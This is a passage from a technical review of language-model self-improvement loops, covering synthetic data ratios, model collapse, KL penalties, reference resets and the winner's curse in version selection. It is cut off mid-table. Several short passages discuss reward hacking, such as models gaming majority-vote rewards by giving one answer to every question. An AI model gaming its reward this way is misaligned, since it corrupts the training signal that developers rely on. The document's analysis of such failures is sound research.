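Once a loop has a pool of sound questions, it can grow its training set by adding questions or by sampling more answers. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compared these options in physics and maths under a fixed budget. Adding a new real question helped more than adding another answer to an old one. Questions that a model wrote from the existing ones also seemed to help, but only because they made the training set bigger. At equal training-set size, extra answers to the original questions worked better. A larger budget or a different kind of task might change that result.

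*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides similar evidence for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by acting in software. As the share of synthetic data grew, success eventually fell 5% below that of training on real data alone. This happened at about 9.4 synthetic items per real one for environments, 3.4 for tasks, and 1.4 for trajectories (records of whole attempts). The paper tested each kind of data with a different generation method, so the methods may explain some of the difference. Still, most pipelines devote the largest share of their compute to trajectories, where the drop came at the lowest ratio of synthetic to real data.

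### Replacing old data or adding to it

After each round, developers can train on the new data alone or combine it with all the earlier data. The best-known evidence on this choice comes from research on model collapse, in which generative models trained on the output of earlier models drift away from the original data.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes two stages of collapse. The model first loses rare material, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Sampling alone can cause the first stage. If a phrase appears in one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of not containing it. A next model that exactly copied a sample without the phrase would never produce it.

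In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Predictions of real text got worse over the rounds. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor, though that run also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. The generation method made a loss of variety more likely, because it searched for highly probable continuations and so left out rare wording before the next model was trained.

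Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. The test loss rose round after round when the old data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

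Accumulated datasets are bigger, so a control experiment grew the replacement data at the same rate. Those models still got worse, but more slowly. The theory for a linear model reproduces all three patterns. If the first round contributes one unit of error from noise, the total after ten rounds is as follows.

| What each round trains on | Contribution of round i | Total after 10 rounds | In the long run |
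|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, fixed size | 1 | 10 | Grows steadily |
| New data only, growing size | 1/i | 2.9 | Grows ever more slowly, without limit |
| All data so far | 1/i² | 1.5 | Never exceeds 1.64 |

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

None of these loops had a verifier, so they provide limited evidence about self-improvement. Costello and colleagues replaced their data every round but filtered each new batch against an answer key, and their model still improved. Keeping the original data is an easy precaution for a filtered loop, but these experiments don't prove that it is necessary.

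### Why fresh real data matters

Avoiding collapse is a low bar, since a loop is supposed to produce a better model than the one it started with. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, worked out when training on a mixture of real and synthetic data can do that. Their model estimates the probabilities of the next word in a given context by counting. In round t it trains on n_t examples, of which a share α_t is fresh real data and the rest comes from the previous model. The expected squared error R follows

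R_t = (n₀/n_t) R₀ + [(n_t − 1)/n_t] (1 − α_t)² R_(t−1).

The first term is new sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the error inherited from the previous model, which fresh data dilutes. If every round uses 1,000 examples, the error settles at 5.2 times its starting value with 10% real data and at 2.3 times with 25%. With no real data, it approaches 1,000 times its starting value.

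Later models therefore never beat the first if the mixture stays the same size, but they can if it grows. Suppose the dataset starts with 1,000 real examples and doubles every round, and the error starts at 1.

| Round | Error with 25% fresh real data | Error with no fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.94 |

All of the benefit here comes from the real data. Round 4 contains 4,000 fresh real examples, and training on those alone would give an error of 0.25. Adding the synthetic examples makes the model worse, so the result is mainly useful to someone who can't tell real examples from synthetic ones, as with text collected from the web.

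Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove a more general limit. If new data contains no information about the truth beyond what was in the first dataset, no estimate made from the new data can be more accurate than the best estimate from the first dataset. Accumulating the old data keeps the error bounded, but the model still doesn't improve on its starting point.

Self-improvement loops can still gain in two ways. They can use an answer key, which adds information about the truth. They can also get more out of the first dataset, because ordinary training may fall well short of the best possible use of it. This second way is why a few rounds could help in the linear theory of self-training.

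Bakshi and Chakraborty compared ways of choosing training data, using a small GPT-2 model and Wikipedia film plots. Training only on synthetic data led to severe collapse, while accumulating data did little harm but brought no improvement. The run that improved seems to be the one that kept a constant share of fresh plots in a growing dataset, but the paper mixes up the labels of its runs and gives that share as a quarter in one place and three-quarters in another.

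### Self-training on plain text

Those were small models, and a larger one might write text good enough to learn from. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested this with OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens of general text and then continued its pretraining on them. It wrote some texts without a prompt and others as continuations of the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

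Average scores on six benchmarks fell in every setting, by 0.9 to 1.5 points for the smaller model and 1.7 to 2.2 for the larger one. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote three times as much text as it needed, and the text was filtered to keep the third with middling perplexity, its score after one round only matched its starting score. Continued training on the same amount of real text improved the smaller model and gave mixed results for the larger one, so the training settings don't fully explain the decline.

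Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the synthetic text and the benchmark scores. The text's quality is more likely to explain the scores. GPT-4o chose the real text over the 7-billion-parameter model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons after one round and in 98% after three.

They conclude that successful self-improvement owes its gains to human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. Their experiments show that plain self-improvement fails, but they inferred the role of the pipelines without removing parts from a successful one to test it. Their conclusion also requires a broad reading of "outside", because the models in *Mind the Gap* improved without an answer key, and Costello and colleagues' small model gained a little even from unfiltered answers. In both cases, people had chosen the questions, and the model practised the task it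 was tested on. A model writing general text has no target and no way to tell which of its outputs are better.

### Easy tasks first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, model a loop that samples n questions per round, writes one answer to each, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. If the current accuracy is x, then with high probability the next accuracy is at least

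F(x) ≈ 1 − γ − A/√x,

leaving out a small correction. The constant A is proportional to 1/√n. A more accurate model gets more answers accepted, which gives it more training data and so a better guarantee for the next round.

With γ = 0.1, A = 0.2 and a starting accuracy of 30%, the guarantee rises to 53%, 63% and 65% in successive rounds, then stays there. From 5% it falls below 1%, because so few answers pass the filter, and from 80% it falls to 68%. The guarantee rises only for tasks of moderate difficulty, here those with a starting accuracy between about 6% and 65%. Quadrupling the number of questions halves A and widens that range to between about 1% and 79%.

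The theory assumes that, apart from a small share γ, every question has a success rate of at least c times the average, and A grows as c shrinks. Skewed data fits this assumption badly. In the earlier example, the success rate is 90% on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. Either γ is a half, which caps the guarantee at 50%, or c is about 0.1, which makes A ten times as large as for questions of equal difficulty. F is also only a lower bound, so accuracy won't necessarily fall when F does.

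Their experiments agreed with the broad pattern. On the easiest DeepMind Mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7% after three rounds, while Qwen2.5-3B rose from 55.9% to 70.4%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600 questions per round but rose to 30.7% with 2,400. The 27.5% starting score is very low for this model, presumably because it had to answer without working through the steps.

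For a curriculum, the theory also assumes that the order of difficulty stays the same as the model trains and that the gaps between neighbouring levels fall within a limited range. It compares the guarantee for training on easy, medium and hard questions in turn with the guarantee for training on an even mixture in every round. The curriculum has the better guarantee when the steps in difficulty are moderate and each round has enough questions. When Llama-3.2-1B learned to find shortest paths in graphs, the curriculum mostly began to outperform the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

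The most useful test varied how strictly Qwen3-8B's three rounds kept to their own levels. The gains below are in points of final accuracy relative to the even mixture, averaged over ten types of maths problem.

| Share of each round from its own level | Average gain | Problem types that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 60% | 2.1 | 0 |
| 73% | 3.1 | 1 |
| 87% | 3.7 | 2 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 4 |

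Full separation was best for only one type and did worse than the mixture for four. One plausible reason is that the last round then contains only hard questions, so the model stops practising the others. The averages somewhat overstate the curriculum's benefit, because two types of arithmetic problem account for four-fifths of the gain at 87%, and Liu, Dong and colleagues left out types where the schedule changed the result by less than a point. A 60% share is a sensible default because it never did worse than the mixture, though several of its gains were within the margin of error. Where the hard level yields few correct answers, the loop will also need extra sampling on it.

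### When to bring in outside answers

Someone running a loop may have the budget for a limited number of answers from a stronger model. Sun and colleagues extended their solver-verifier equations to this case by letting outside answers improve the verifier. In their equations, the result depends on the total amount of outside data, regardless of when the loop uses it.

They tested this over ten rounds by replacing the model's own selected answers to some questions with answers from DeepSeek-V3. Each replacement stayed in place for the remaining rounds.

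| Outside answers | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 88.5 | 49.2 | 88.7 |
| All in the first round | 46.3 | 88.5 | 53.5 | 88.3 |
| Spread evenly | 46.6 | 88.4 | 52.7 | 88.2 |
| All in the eighth round | 45.8 | 88.9 | 51.3 | 87.2 |

The timing of the outside data changed the final score by 0.5 to 2.2 points, which Sun and colleagues call slight. For Llama on MATH, however, outside answers added 4.3 points when they came first and only 2.2 when they came late, so waiting roughly halved the gain. The derivation assumes that the share of outside data in any one round is small, but two of the three schedules used all of it in a single round. The scores are also on the training questions, so they don't measure how far the gain carries over to other questions.

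Whether the outside answers were better than the model's own mattered more. On GSM8K, using outside answers from the start made Llama's training answers 1.6 points less accurate than the ones it selected from its own output, and all three schedules ended with lower scores than the run without outside answers. Where outside answers made the training answers more accurate, the average result improved, but the gain was not proportional to the increase in accuracy. On MATH, Phi-4-mini gained 1.2 points from training answers that were 5.9 points more accurate, while Llama gained 3.4 points from training answers that were 1.0 point more accurate.

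It therefore makes sense to compare a small labelled sample of outside answers with the model's own selected answers before buying more outside answers. If the outside answers are better, the Llama results support using them early, and the Phi results give no strong reason to wait.

### The choices side by side

| Choice | What speaks for it | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a self-written task only if it runs and gives the same output twice | Every gated run learned, and every ungated Python run collapsed | Answers agree more often while their true accuracy falls, or almost no new tasks get in |
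| Add real questions before sampling more answers | A new real question beat another answer to an old one at equal cost | The training set grows, but scores on unfamiliar questions don't |
| Keep the original data in every round | It limited the damage in loops without a verifier | The model predicts held-out human text less well |
| Draw about 60% of each round from its own difficulty level, moving from easy to hard | It beat an even mixture on all ten types of problem | Scores on easy tasks fall, or hard tasks yield few correct answers |
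| Use outside answers early if they beat the model's own | They raised average MATH scores by one to three points | The outside answers are less accurate than the ones they replace |

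## Limiting how far each round changes the model

If every round damages a model a little, smaller changes per round should do less damage. Developers can penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, restart from the original weights, have the model learn from an average of its recent weights, keep its answers varied, or take fewer training steps. These methods have helped in several loops with a sound reward. They have done little in loops where the model's own votes decide the reward, and the most direct experiment on chained rounds is too noisy to show whether smaller changes help.

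### What a KL penalty constrains

With a KL penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference).

Trainers often calculate the penalty for each token as β × (log p_model − log p_reference). If the reference model gives a token a probability of 50% and the trained model gives it 90%, the penalty is 0.59β.

At common strengths, the KL penalty does little to stop training from increasing the reward. Suppose the reference model's programs pass their tests 25% of the time. The smallest divergence that lets the model pass every time is log(1/0.25), or 1.39, which it reaches by producing only the passing programs, in their original relative proportions. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.07, while the average reward rises by 0.75.

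The penalty has more effect on variety. If the model always wrote one particular passing program, which the reference wrote 1% of the time, the divergence would be log 100, or 4.61, and the penalty would be 0.23. This model and the varied one both get full reward, but the varied one's penalty is 0.16 lower.

A penalty also has little effect on behaviour that has almost disappeared. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model that either answers or abstains, with a single number v setting the probability p of answering. The gradients of the reward and the penalty both contain the factor p(1 − p), and the penalty's gradient has size β × p(1 − p) × (the distance v has moved). If p started at 50%, this is 0.20β once p has fallen to 10%, 0.05β at 1% and 0.007β at 0.1%. The penalty therefore has to act early, because it can hardly bring back a behaviour the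 model no longer shows.

The usual penalty also covers only the answers the model writes to its training questions. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) instead applies the penalty to earlier data, which keeps the old predictions stable while the model learns something new. Mixing pretraining data into the new training data greatly reduced forgetting, and text the model had written itself also worked.

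### The original model or the latest one as reference

By the formula behind sharpening, the best solution for a fixed reward r multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. If the trainer resets the reference to the latest model after every round, and each round reaches its best solution, the probability after i rounds is proportional to

original probability × e^(ir/β).

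Running i rounds and resetting the reference to the latest model each time gives the same result as one round against the original model with a penalty of β/i. Resetting the reference therefore limits only how far the model moves in each round, while keeping the original reference limits how far it moves in total. With β = 0.5, an answer that the verifier accepts, whether right or wrong, rises from a probability of 1% to 7% after one round. It stays at 7% if the reference is fixed, but if the reference is reset, it rises to 36% after the second round and 80% after the third.

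In practice, resets can do better than this equivalence suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a fixed penalty and with a penalty that shrank to β/i around the original model. Resets performed best, followed by the shrinking penalty and then the fixed one. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model close to the good region it has just found.

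*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives a more practical reason for resets. During a long training run, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. Replacing the reference with a recent snapshot and resetting the optimiser's running statistics let the model keep improving.

The reference model and the starting checkpoint of a round are separate choices, but experiments often use the same checkpoint for both, as *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) does. That makes it hard to tell which choice is responsible for a result.

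### Elastic weight consolidation

A KL penalty limits changes in a model's outputs, whereas elastic weight consolidation limits changes in its weights. It protects each weight according to how much an older skill depends on it. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning with the loss

new loss + (λ/2) × Σ F_k (θ_k − θ_k,old)²,

where θ_k is a weight and θ_k,old is its value after pretraining. F_k estimates the weight's importance as its average squared gradient on the old task, here over 100 batches of pretraining-style text. If F is 4 for one weight and 0.01 for another, moving the important weight costs 400 times as much as moving the other by the same amount.

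The method needs data that represents the old skills, and it stores two extra numbers for every weight. It scores each weight separately, so it doesn't account for damage from several weights changing together. The right λ depends on the scale of F, and the experiment tested values of λ from 1,000 to 40,000.

### A penalty on chained training runs

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) tested several remedies on chains of short training runs, which Lin calls campaigns. Lin trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, which wrote 16 Python programs for each competitive-programming problem. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test.

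In a preliminary run of 200 steps with plain REINFORCE, the 7B model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by the end. This was a single run with one random seed.

Lin tested KL penalties by training the 7B model in three chained campaigns of 50 steps. The pass rate peaked at 94% or higher in every campaign. The table gives the pass rates in percent at the end of each campaign and the start of the next.

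| KL penalty | End of 1 | Start of 2 | End of 2 | Start of 3 | End of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 63 | 75 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 56 | 10 | 75 | 8 |
| Rising from 0.01 to 0.03 | 0 | 63 | 6 | 63 | 0 |

Lin concludes that penalties don't prevent collapse and can make it worse by anchoring the model to the damaged model from the end of the previous campaign. A bad anchor can't explain the result of the first campaign, where the anchor was the original model. The paper labels the 0.05 runs "EWC", but they used an ordinary KL penalty with no importance weights, so they don't test elastic weight consolidation.

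### Early stopping, memory and GRPO

The main experiment used ten campaigns of up to 20 steps each. Lin tested plain REINFORCE, two ways of managing the chain, and one change to the update rule.

Early stopping sets each campaign's length from the step at which the previous campaign's pass rate peaked. The new campaign starts from the weights saved at that step, and its length is the peak step plus 3, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. If one campaign peaks at step 9, the next starts from the step 9 weights and runs for 12 steps. A fall in the pass rate during the current campaign does not end it early, so the rule relies on the next peak coming after about as many steps as the last one.

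The memory system, CARE, acts only after a campaign has ended. It compares the final pass rate with the peak, carries the peak checkpoint forward, and schedules a shorter trial campaign if the drop was large. It also adjusts its threshold for what counts as a collapse.

| Model | Update rule | Control | Final pass@1 (%) | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | REINFORCE | None | 4.9 | 2.1 to 9.5 | 5 |
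| 3B | REINFORCE | Memory | 9.5 | 6.3 to 12.7 | 5 |
| 7B | REINFORCE | None | 11.8 | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| 7B | REINFORCE | Memory | 13.8 | 2.8 to 27.3 | 5 |
| 7B | REINFORCE | Early stopping | 22.2 | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
| 7B | GRPO | None | 20.7 | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |
| 7B | GRPO | Memory | 20.4 | 10.9 to 28.6 | 5 |
| 7B | GRPO | Early stopping | 17.0 | 0.0 to 28.1 | 3 |

Early stopping had the highest average at 7B and used about 22 GPU-hours per chain instead of 40, but it was run with only three seeds, so its lead may not hold. The memory system led by 14 points at 7B after three seeds, and two more seeds cut its lead to 2.

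At 3B, memory nearly doubled the average, and early stopping reached 8.2%. Lin compared the memory and plain runs seed by seed and found an average difference of 4.6 points, with a bootstrap interval of 0.4 to 8.9. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the five seeds. Bootstrap intervals from only five values tend to be too narrow, and a t-interval on the same differences runs from about −2.4 to 11.7. Because that interval includes zero, the benefit at 3B is plausible but not established.

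GRPO helped at 7B without changing how the chain was run. If all 16 programs pass, GRPO doesn't update the model, whereas plain REINFORCE, which apparently had no baseline here, still makes them all more probable. GRPO may have scored higher because it made fewer needless updates, although it averaged only 6.8% at 3B.

Within a campaign, scores fell from peak to end by an average of 17.6 points under REINFORCE and 16.5 under GRPO. GRPO raised the average peak from 34.3% to 36.9% and the average final score from 16.6% to 20.4%. Lin attributes this to better carry-over between campaigns. Both chains averaged 19% at the end of the first campaign, but by the end of the tenth REINFORCE had fallen to 15% and GRPO had risen to 21%.

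Lin expected early stopping to add to GRPO's gains because GRPO had not removed the drop. It added 2.7 and 3.7 points on two seeds. On the third, the model ended its ninth campaign at around 33%, reached 35% in the tenth and finished at zero.

### How much of the collapse is noise

According to Lin's appendix, each step's pass rate comes from 16 programs for one randomly chosen problem. If a model's true pass rate were 20% on every problem and never changed, a single measurement would typically be off by 10 points. The highest of 20 measurements would be, on average, about 20 points above the last. Chance alone could therefore produce a drop of about 17 points, and the drop would be similar under REINFORCE and GRPO.

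Averaging over five steps reduces the noise in some of the curves, but real problems differ in difficulty, which adds noise. Lin also found that on average 78% of each drop happened in a single step and interprets this as a sudden collapse, but moving from an easy problem to a hard one would look the same.

Other results in the paper point the same way:

- In the KL test, the model with a 0.05 penalty ended its first campaign at 7% and started its second at 56%. If the second campaign began with the weights from the end of the first, as the explanation about bad anchors requires, the same weights produced both scores.
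- Lin trained checkpoints from the 200-step run for another 20 steps. The one from the peak went from 63% to 81%, and the one from the collapsed phase went from 41% to zero. Averaged over all 20 steps, however, they scored 27% and 24%.
- After five plain campaigns, the 7B models averaged 12.3% in one evaluation and 41.5% in another. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and 34.2% in the same two evaluations, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

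Before any training, the 7B model scored 25% in a single measurement, and none of the 7B averages in the table is higher. The remedies may have limited the damage, but the experiment doesn't show that any of them improved on the model Lin started with.

Some of the collapse may still be real, since averaging over five seeds per setting removes some of the noise. Lin attributes it to over-optimisation, in which the model settles into a narrow set of brittle habits that earn reward. That explanation doesn't fit the data well, because the pass rate that fell was also the training reward. Under majority voting, by contrast, the reward rose while accuracy fell. A falling reward suggests unstable updates, which a KL penalty doesn't always prevent.

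### Fewer steps per round

A developer can also set a small number of training steps per round in advance. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested this on models that label the emotion and emphasis in recorded speech and then train on their own labels. With 50 passes over the data per round, the labels got worse. In one emphasis test that started with 1% of the data labelled, the F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Training stayed stable with three or ten passes per round. Ten gave the most consistent results, though three sometimes did better in late rounds.

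In reinforcement learning, the number of updates on each batch of answers also matters. He et al. had a model answer 64 questions at a time, with majority votes as the reward. Training lasted longest when they updated the model once per batch. It collapsed within 20 steps when they updated the model after every question, so that most of the answers came from an outdated version.

Rounds can also be too small. In Sick and colleagues' loop, the final MMLU score was 43.8 with 57 self-written examples per round, 47.7 with 285, and 46.9 with 570.

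Lower learning rates also reduce forgetting, according to *Forgetting in Language Models*, but they require many more steps. An early version of Lin's memory system halved the learning rate after each collapse. After three campaigns, its 7B models averaged 12.1%, compared with 24.2% for plain training, with three seeds each. Lin then redesigned the system so that it no longer changed the learning rate.

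### Restarting from the original model

STaR and ReST-EM retrain the original model in every round, so errors in the weights can't build up directly. But the model has to learn everything again each time, and progress carries over only through the training data.

*Self-Error-Instruct* (2025) compared training a model on three rounds of data in turn, continuing from the latest model each time, with training the original model once on all the data.

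| Test | Model | Restarted | Continued | Gain from restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 | −0.2 |
| GSM8K | Mathstral | 82.9 | 82.0 | 0.9 |
| MATH | Llama3 | 28.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 2.1 |
| MATH | Mathstral | 53.7 | 48.0 | 5.7 |

Restarting did better in five of the six comparisons, by up to 5.7 points. But the restarted model also saw all the data together, while the continued one trained on a small selection in each round. The paper suggests that those small selections caused overfitting, so the benefit may come from combining the data rather than from the fresh weights.

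*Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found a similar advantage on writing tasks. A model trained from an already fine-tuned checkpoint reached 96% of the performance of one trained from the base model.

But restarting doesn't prevent the later decline. In Zhong and colleagues' five-round test on medical questions, STaR and ReST-EM both restarted and still declined.

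### Averaged-weight teachers

In Sick and colleagues' loop, the student learns from a teacher that sees the answer and whose weights are a running average of the student's own. After step k,

teacher_k = (1 − a) × teacher_(k−1) + a × student_k.

With a = 0.05, the teacher's weights are an average over roughly the last 20 steps, so one bad batch has little effect on the next batch's targets. The original weights make up 36% of the teacher after 20 steps but less than 1% after 100. An averaged teacher, like a moving reference, therefore limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move from the original.

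Averaging accounted for most of the gain. Without it (a = 1), the loop raised Gemma 4 E2B's MMLU score only from 37.5 to 38.1. The score reached 44.2 with a = 0.20, 47.7 with a = 0.05 and 45.2 with a = 0.01, probably because the teacher followed the student too slowly at the lowest setting. The averaged model also scored 1.8 points higher than the student it came from. Even when the teacher was given no answer, the score rose to 40.6, possibly because the student was learning from its own average.

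The score was 43.1 after three rounds, 47.7 after seven, and 46.2 after both 12 and 20. The drop from the peak is about twice the standard deviation of 0.8 points that Sick and colleagues found across three seeds, so it may be real, but the score was no lower after 20 rounds than after 12. The default settings also had the highest MMLU scores, so the 47.7 is slightly inflated.

The loss function also caps each token's contribution at about 0.5, however much the student and teacher disagree, so an odd token in a faulty answer can't dominate an update. The design needs only one extra copy of the weights, although generating and checking the data takes more resources than keeping that copy.

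### Entropy control

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. An entropy of 0.40 corresponds to about 1.5 equally likely choices per token, and 0.10 to about 1.1.

*ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B to turn questions into database queries. Without a KL penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy soon levelled off. With a penalty of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and none after that, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising well past that point. The penalty was needed only early, when the model was losing variety fastest.

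Looser clipping is another option. If one update can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth of its current value, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that shares its name with the set of maths problems, allows larger increases than decreases so that the probability of rare correct choices can rise faster.

A software problem can also cause entropy to collapse. In one run described in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen-3-8B's entropy collapsed under DAPO, but it rose rapidly in the same setting after fixes to the numerical precision. The paper suggests that some published collapses had the same cause, so it is worth checking the precision settings before adding a penalty.

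High entropy can be a sign of failure. After its collapse, Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote nearly random text with very high entropy, so a rule that only prevents low entropy would have missed the problem. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak.

### Strength, reference or reward

The studies of KL penalties seem to contradict each other, but their rewards came from very different places.

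| Study | Penalty | Source of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | 0.001 | Majority vote of the current model | Collapse |
| Shafayat and colleagues | 0.001 | Majority vote of the original model, kept fixed | Stable |
| He and colleagues | 0.005 | Majority vote of the current model | Collapse about 40 steps later than without a penalty |
| *ReToolSQL* | 0.005, falling to zero | Presumably the query's result | Accuracy rose for longer |
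| Lin | 0.05 | Unit tests | Low pass rates at the end of every campaign |

Differences in the penalty's strength don't explain this pattern. A penalty of 0.005 worked with database queries and did almost nothing with majority votes, while a penalty of 0.05 didn't visibly help Lin's models. The numbers aren't perfectly comparable, because some training programs sum the penalty over an answer and others average it.

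A much stronger penalty might still help when the reward comes from majority votes. Suppose a model's answers agree with the majority 60% of the time, and the original model gives the answer 1 to a typical question 1% of the time. Always answering 1 would raise the reward by 0.4 and incur a penalty of at least 4.6β, which is only about 0.02 at β = 0.005. β would have to reach about 0.09 for the penalty to cancel the gain, and a penalty that strong might slow genuine learning too.

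The evidence about the reference model is weaker. Resetting it helped in two studies, but neither used a reward based on the model's current votes. With such a reward, a moving reference would take on the model's mistakes. Testing Lin's explanation that a damaged reference caused the later collapses would require a run that keeps the original model as the reference throughout.

Whether training collapses depends most on the reward. Shafayat and colleagues' two runs in the table had the same penalty and differed only in where the labels came from. Training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also avoided collapse for three full passes. The reward on those problems soon levelled off at around 0.9, so cheating could raise it only a little further. They argue that penalties designed for a fixed reward can't stabilise one that changes with the model. In their runs, the penalty worked against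 the changes that the votes rewarded, which mostly made training more erratic.

Sick and colleagues' loop fits this explanation even though it has no outside check. Its student is trained to copy a teacher that has been given an answer to that particular question, rather than rewarded for agreeing with itself. Giving the same answer to every question would increase the student's loss, so the averaged teacher only has to smooth out noise, not counteract the training signal.

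## Measuring a round's gain and deciding whether to keep the change

The score used to select a version usually overstates how good that version is, because the version was selected partly by luck. When a loop chooses between versions on 16 tasks, the overstatement can exceed 10 points. Scoring the first and latest versions on a few dozen tasks that the loop hasn't used removes this bias on average. Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change reduces the number of useless changes, but it hasn't clearly led to better final systems.

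### The noise in a paired comparison

Suppose the incumbent and a candidate answer the same n tasks. Give each task +1 if only the candidate gets it right, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they tie. The average is the measured gain. If the two versions disagree on a share q of tasks and the true gain is Δ, the average squared score is q, so the variance of one score is

v = q − Δ².

Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance v by n, so the standard error is √(v/n). In the editing loops that Hu and Tang ran, v was between about 0.03 and 0.2. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

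| Selection tasks | v = 0.03 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| 64 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Sixteen tasks are too few to detect a real gain of three points. Scoring the two versions on different tasks would make the comparison even less precise. At 50% accuracy with 16 tasks each, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 17.7 points.

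Randomly sampling answers increases v. If a version solves each task half the time, two runs of it disagree on half the tasks, so v is 0.5 and the standard error on 64 tasks is 8.8 points. Averaging eight answers per task reduces the standard error to 3.1 points.

### The winner's curse

When the loop scores four candidates and keeps the best, the winner will probably look better than the incumbent even if all four are only as good as it, an effect called the winner's curse. The highest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03, so the winner's score is too high by about 1.03 times the noise specific to each candidate. In Hu and Tang's data, that noise made up roughly half of v, and the rest was luck shared by all the candidates, such as an unusually low score for the incumbent. With v = 0.1 and 16 tasks, the specific noise is 5.6 points and the winner's gain is overstated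 by 5.8 points.

Real differences between candidates reduce the problem, because the winner then owes more of its lead to merit. If the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of s and the specific noise is e, the expected overstatement for four candidates is

1.03 × e² / √(s² + e²).

With s at 5 points, this comes to 4.3 points for 16 tasks, 1.4 for 64 and 0.4 for 256.

The overstatement grows when most proposals are harmful, because a bad candidate needs a large measurement error in its favor to be accepted. If a candidate is truly 7.9 points worse than the incumbent, and the difference is measured with a standard error of 7.9 points, it scores higher than the incumbent about 16% of the time. In those cases it looks four points better on average, which overstates its effect by 12 points.

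*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes a run in which no proposal changes anything. If every score is an independent draw, the k-th score is the highest so far with probability 1/k. Adding up these probabilities gives an average of 2.9 acceptances from 25 useless proposals, 4.2 from 99 and 6.5 from 1,000. After 99 proposals, the highest score exceeds the starting score by an average of 2.51 times the noise in one score. If that noise is four points, the average apparent gain is about ten points. Scores on a reused set of tasks tend to rise and fall together, so the effect should be smaller in real loops.

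### Measured and real gains in editing loops

Hu and Tang tracked both numbers. In their main experiments, Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own one-sentence instructions, usually for 20 rounds. The datasets were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. They measured true accuracy on 600 held-out tasks.

In some runs they also scored every rejected rewrite on the held-out set. On TREC, at least three-quarters of the first round's rewrites helped. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

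For their main study, they fixed the hypotheses before starting the runs and used eight random seeds per setting. The loop accepted the best rewrite whenever it scored higher than the current version, a rule known as greedy acceptance. "Excess" in the table is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, in points.

| Task and model | Held-out gain, 16 tasks | Excess, 16 tasks | Held-out gain, 256 tasks | Excess, 256 tasks |
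|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
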